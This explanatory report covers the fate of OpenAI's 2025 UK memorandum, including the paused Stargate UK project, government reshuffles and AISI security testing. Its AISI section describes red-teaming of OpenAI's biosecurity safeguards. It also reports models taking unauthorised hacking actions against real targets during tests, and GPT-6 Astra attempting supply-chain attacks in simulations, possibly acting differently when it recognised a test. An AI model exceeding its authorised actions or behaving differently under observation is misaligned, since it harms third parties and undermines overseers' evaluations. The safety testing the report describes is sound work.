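British electricity was already expensive when OpenAI announced the project in September 2025. Narayan told an MP, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Zones* (2026), that energy pricing and the regulatory environment had not changed since the North East zone was announced. This is a fair defence against the charge that ministers scared OpenAI away, but an awkward one, because it means that power had not become cheaper in seven months.

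The complaint about regulation is harder to assess. OpenAI did not say which rules it meant, as TechRadar's *OpenAI halts £31 billion Stargate UK project over rising energy costs* pointed out, and most people assumed copyright. The government had planned to let AI companies train models on copyrighted work. After a backlash from musicians, including Elton John and Dua Lipa, it adopted a holding position in late March that barred open access to such work. The pause came about two weeks later, which fits the copyright explanation, but the dispute concerns training models, and OpenAI had described Stargate UK as a way of running them.

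The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones told Computer Weekly that blaming regulation was "laughable", since companies face similar copyright issues elsewhere in Europe. The Conservative peer Chris Holmes was more sympathetic to the complaint about regulation. He thought ministers had left everyone uncertain by avoiding the copyright question, and he wanted a general AI bill.

OpenAI also had financial reasons to pause. Bloomberg Law reported that the company was scaling back its spending plans before a public share listing. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer for the government, thought the listing had made OpenAI more careful about risk. He also cited rising building costs, fragile chip supplies and reports of trouble in similar American projects, and suggested that OpenAI might be using the pause to press ministers for clearer support.

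The government preferred the financial explanation. In Parallel Parliament's *Capital Investment* (2026), Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government in the Lords, called the pause part of a "wider recalibration" of OpenAI's global Stargate programme and denied that it reflected conditions specific to Britain. Ministers had an obvious interest in saying so, but her account agrees with Bloomberg's. Both explanations probably apply. OpenAI needed to spend less, and the British project was easy to drop because electricity was expensive and the company had promised only to explore possibilities there.

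Lloyd cited a large permanent office in London, which would double OpenAI's headcount there, as evidence that the company was not leaving. Narayan had already told MPs that London would become OpenAI's largest research hub outside the United States. He dated that announcement to February 2025, but probably meant 2026. The government's July 2025 headline about a bigger London office therefore looks sounder than its claims about data centres. But little of the expansion can be credited to the memorandum, because OpenAI described it at the time as a separate decision.

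### Cobalt Park and Loughton

In July 2026 The Guardian reported, based on freedom of information requests, that OpenAI had apparently never visited Cobalt Park. According to AInauten's *OpenAI’s apparent failure to visit key site raises questions over UK investment*, the responses suggested that neither OpenAI nor Nscale had met the local authorities. Nvidia did not have contact with local officials until February 2026, five months after the announcement.

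Stan (2026), in *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*, also wrote that OpenAI "apparently" failed to visit the site. The qualifier matters because a council's records show whom its officials met, but would not necessarily show that an engineer had walked around a private business park. Nscale said its chief commercial officer had been to North Tyneside, but did not say whether he or she had met officials there, according to IT Home (2026), a Chinese technology site that summarised The Guardian's article at length. When asked directly, OpenAI did not say that anybody had visited and repeated its statement from April.

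Unnamed people who knew about the preparations made a more damaging claim. They said the government had hurriedly asked Nscale and OpenAI to put a project at Cobalt Park because it needed a big announcement for President Trump's state visit in September 2025. One thought the plan never had a chance. These sources may have had reasons to blame ministers, and nobody has confirmed their account. If they are right, the state visit did more to create Stargate UK than the memorandum did, although the July agreement may have made the government's approach to the companies easier.

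The Guardian also examined the £30 billion of potential investment that ministers had advertised. Blackstone, the American investment firm, accounted for £10 billion, which was for a separate data centre. The other £20 billion was an estimate of what the site would need, and no partners had committed to provide it. Narayan had responded to worries about the zone by saying that it did not depend on any single investor and that Cobalt Park was talking to several other possible customers.

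Much of the coverage confused Stargate UK with another Nscale project, a £2 billion data centre planned for Loughton in Essex. That centre was to house a supercomputer for Microsoft, and OpenAI was not involved. The companies announced both projects around the time of the state visit. The Guardian found that the Loughton site was still a scaffolding yard, and TechRadar later cited this when it asked whether Stargate UK was a "paper tiger". The question is reasonable about Nscale, which was the partner in both projects, but the yard was not the Stargate UK site, which was about 250 miles away at Cobalt Park.

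In October 2026 Microsoft pulled out of Nscale's Loughton data centre after grid officials reportedly told Nscale that the site would have no power until the 2030s. Nscale had expected a connection by the end of 2026, according to *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026). The company says it will still build there and is looking for other sources of electricity. Loughton's problem was a grid connection near London, while OpenAI had complained about the price of power, so the Loughton case does not prove that energy influenced OpenAI's decision, but it does make that more plausible.

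The government had done little to test either plan in public. An MP asked what checks DSIT had made before announcing Nscale's $2.5 billion investment in Britain, and Narayan replied that it was up to the private investor to confirm delivery and commercial plans (Parallel Parliament, *Nscale*, 2026). In another answer on Parallel Parliament, he made the same point about preventing further withdrawals after the pause, but added that the government was still working with OpenAI on computing capacity.

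By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a restart. *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026), an AFP article published by BNN Bloomberg, says OpenAI "withdrew" from the partnership, while the company says only that it paused. After eight months, there is less and less difference between a pause and a withdrawal. No new government deployment of OpenAI's models has come to light that ministers credit to the memorandum.

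### Who holds the agreement now

The ministers who made and inherited the agreement have left office. Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as Prime Minister in July 2026 and broke up DSIT. Kendall left the government, and headlines around Young (2026), *Liz Kendall exits government as her tech department faces the axe*, show that Kyle, by then business secretary, lost his post in the same reshuffle. Altman, who signed for OpenAI, still runs the company.

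Narayan, who answered most of Parliament's questions about OpenAI as a junior minister, became the first AI minister to attend Cabinet, according to Stanciuc's *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister* (2026). He leads a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government. Patrick Vallance, the former science minister, chairs it and reports directly to Burnham, according to the UK Government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. The Taskforce sits with Louise Haigh, whom the UK Government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) lists as minister for the Cabinet Office.

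The Cabinet Office covers only two of the memorandum's three working sections, those on public-sector adoption and AISI. The official UK government fact sheet does not identify who takes over the Growth Zones. They seem to fit best in Jonathan Reynolds's enlarged business department, since it covers new industries and supporting infrastructure. Narayan is a minister in both departments, and a Commons committee addressed him as such in its September letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026).

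Tom Loosemore, a founder of the Government Digital Service, noted that the government's AI incubator, which built Humphrey, would move to the culture department. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, questioned how much of this work, now scattered across departments, Narayan would oversee day to day. One consultant who works closely with the government told Ball that he had given up on getting anything done before September or October, while officials found out whom they worked for.

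## Security research with the AI Security Institute

OpenAI and AISI were working together well before July 2025. The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That November, at a summit at Bletchley Park, AI developers voluntarily agreed to let the institute test models before release. In 2024, Computer Weekly reported that MPs were worried by accounts of developers whose models the institute could not access. But the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model, which the institute carried out with its American counterpart and published in December 2024.

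In the memorandum, OpenAI and the UK government added the possibility of an information sharing programme, safety research and joint work on safeguards. TechRepublic's *UK Deepens Ties With OpenAI to Compete With US & China* reported the programme as settled. The joint work on safeguards had already started.

### The safeguard tests of 2025

In May 2025, two months before the signing, AISI began red-teaming OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, trying to make them fail so that OpenAI could fix them. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (September 2025). AISI tested the safeguards in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks online for its user, and in the GPT-5 model. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and the testing continued through both launches.

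AISI got access that no real attacker would have. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the models with some restrictions removed, and its internal rules on biological misuse. AISI could also read the reasoning of the automated monitors that look for dangerous use. During the tests, OpenAI switched off some protections, including its system for banning accounts, so AISI could examine the other parts one at a time.

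The two teams met roughly once a week. AISI would look for weaknesses, OpenAI would strengthen the safeguards, and AISI would try again. This produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI dealt with some by changing the product and others by changing how it enforced its rules or retraining the classifiers that flag dangerous content. Testing the whole product was especially useful because it exposed faults in how OpenAI had configured it.

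AISI judged that the safeguards as a whole had grown substantially stronger. Towards the end, its specialists could still find general ways past the full system, but only with sophisticated techniques and after setting off many warnings. OpenAI would probably have spotted and banned an outsider who tried the same thing.

OpenAI published that judgement and had an obvious interest in it. AISI's own statement, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, is only a few paragraphs long. It confirms that the work was voluntary and that OpenAI provided non-public tools and details of its safeguards, then refers readers to the company for the rest. AISI is unlikely to have done that if OpenAI had misreported its conclusions. Still, neither published a measure of how much harder the safeguards had become to defeat, so outsiders have to take "substantially" on trust.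 AISI's director, Beaumont (2025), later wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute's biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, but did not say how many were found at each company.

In the same article, OpenAI describes work by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let a skilled attacker take control of a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. AISI took no part in this work, which did not involve biology.

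The tests began in May, so the July memorandum cannot have prompted them. It might have helped the work continue after it was signed, but OpenAI did not mention it in the article, published seven weeks later. The memorandum's line about safeguards may only have described work that officials knew was under way.

### Whether the information programme exists

In an official statement in December 2025, Beaumont wrote that AISI had "deepened" its collaborations with OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere as part of their memoranda with the government, but he gave no examples. He also said all three memoranda included commitments to work with AISI, which is a generous reading of the OpenAI text.

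He was much more specific about Google DeepMind, whose new research partnership with AISI involves shared data, joint publications and named subjects, including how to monitor a model's written reasoning and how AI affects the economy. AISI announced that partnership in its own post, and did the same for later partnerships with Microsoft and the voice company ElevenLabs. By late October 2026, it had listed no such post about an information sharing programme with OpenAI.

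AISI announces its partnerships so readily that it would probably have announced a new programme, so most likely nobody set up a separate one. OpenAI certainly shares information with AISI, since AISI could not otherwise test unreleased models. If officials count that sharing as the programme, then it effectively exists, and most of it predates the memorandum.

### Tests and money in 2026

AISI continued to test OpenAI's models in 2026. In the spring it reported that GPT-5.5 was among the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks, and the second to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks. In August it disclosed 19 unauthorised actions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The actions took place during AISI's own tests and targeted real people and organisations.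 AISI later published an analysis of what had gone wrong and described the security changes it had made.

The next month, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new model had attempted unauthorised cyber-attacks more often than its predecessors in wholly simulated tests before its release. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, noted that AISI had published an accompanying 32-page report and named its main limitation, which was that the model might have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. OpenAI's own safety document, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, has sections on AISI's evaluations of the model's alignment and of how well people can monitor it.

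AISI was already testing OpenAI's models before release in 2024, so the memorandum isn't needed to explain any of this work. OpenAI's financial support came later. In February 2026 it gave £5.6 million to AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research into making AI systems act as people intend, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. This was about a fifth of the project's total of just over £27 million, which supports some 60 projects. The funding may not be repeated, since AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

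A much larger contribution followed on 24 October. In the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the government promised £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster. OpenAI will provide £100 million, and Anthropic up to the same amount. OpenAI's share consists of computing and model credits and access to its most capable relevant models, so the laboratory can spend it only on OpenAI's services. OpenAI's cost is probably well below £100 million, because credits are usually valued at what customers would pay.

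The laboratory will be an independent non-profit, separate from AISI, and will use OpenAI's models rather than examine them. Koopman (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic back £100m UK AI biosecurity lab* that the announcement came shortly before the Budget, as part of a package of more than £600 million. The Cabinet Office does not mention the memorandum, although the laboratory would have been a very good example to cite if the government had wanted to show results from it.

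### Access without a right to it

The case for voluntary cooperation is that AISI learns things it could not learn from outside. The AI minister, Narayan, told Computer Weekly that AISI was building scientific capability inside government to understand AI systems "as they evolve, not after the fact". The 2025 tests support him, because AISI staff read the monitors' reasoning and tried out a prototype safeguard, which they could not have done with an ordinary ChatGPT account. After months of this work, they also know better what to ask for next time.

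Critics reply that OpenAI can withdraw all of this whenever it likes. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made this point in *Guardrails for growth* in November 2026. The committee called AISI's work "invaluable" but pointed out that AISI is not a regulator. It wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The memorandum does not guarantee any of these things either.

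So far OpenAI does not seem to have punished AISI for its unfavourable report on GPT-6 Astra. Two months after that report, on 1 December, AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It ran the tests with the cyber safeguards disabled, which ordinary customers can't do, so OpenAI must still have been cooperating. But this is one company over a few months, and OpenAI might stop cooperating if a report threatened a major launch.

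The second worry is whether AISI can examine OpenAI impartially. Kirkwood predicted in 2025 that ministers would be lenient with American AI companies while courting them, and ministers have since accepted more from OpenAI. The Cabinet Office, which took over AISI in the July reorganisation, also announced OpenAI's contribution to the laboratory.

AISI does not depend on OpenAI's money. The £5.6 million went into research grants, and in October the government gave AISI a further £120 million, according to *英国拨款1亿英镑建AI生物安全实验室* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg story on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Political pressure is harder to rule out, but the timing of the GPT-6 Astra report counts against it. AISI published the report less than four weeks before ministers announced the laboratory. Ministers were presumably still settling the terms with OpenAI, which would have been the time to keep AISI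 quiet if they had wanted to.

Outsiders cannot see what, if anything, AISI agreed to leave out. Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, has argued that AISI should insist on open publication when companies support safety research (Koopman, 2026, *Nvidia's $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'*). He was talking about Nvidia, and worried that researchers who rely on one supplier's tools may end up with tests that suit that supplier. AISI has come close to his standard with its 2026 evaluations. It published far less about the biological safeguards, with good reason, because a detailed account could help someone defeat them.

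British law gives AISI little power to act if developers don't cooperate. The government once promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models and a law establishing the institute, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. By November 2026 it had delivered neither general rules nor a power to demand models, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had listed ten gaps, including the lack of access powers and the lack of any power to halt a release. A research group has called for a regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap*.

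According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, ministers tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 19 October that would let the government inspect AI companies, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. The powers would apply to developers whose models are used by essential services such as energy companies, which is narrower than a right to examine every new model. The government could not use them immediately, because Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says consultation and secondary legislation would have to follow.

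Smith opposes the clause and fears that it will delay Britain's access to new models. She cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. The EU has a general AI law and Britain does not, so the difference of four percentage points gives a rough idea of how many more releases such a law might delay or prevent, though other rules differ too. An effect of that size would matter, but it would fall far short of cutting Britain off from new models.

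In December, Reynolds, the business secretary, went further, telling the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models and was "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). He has a point about leverage, since most of the leading developers are in the United States or China, beyond the reach of British courts. But if companies would leave the British market rather than accept compulsory testing, AISI's access does depend on their goodwill, as the critics say.
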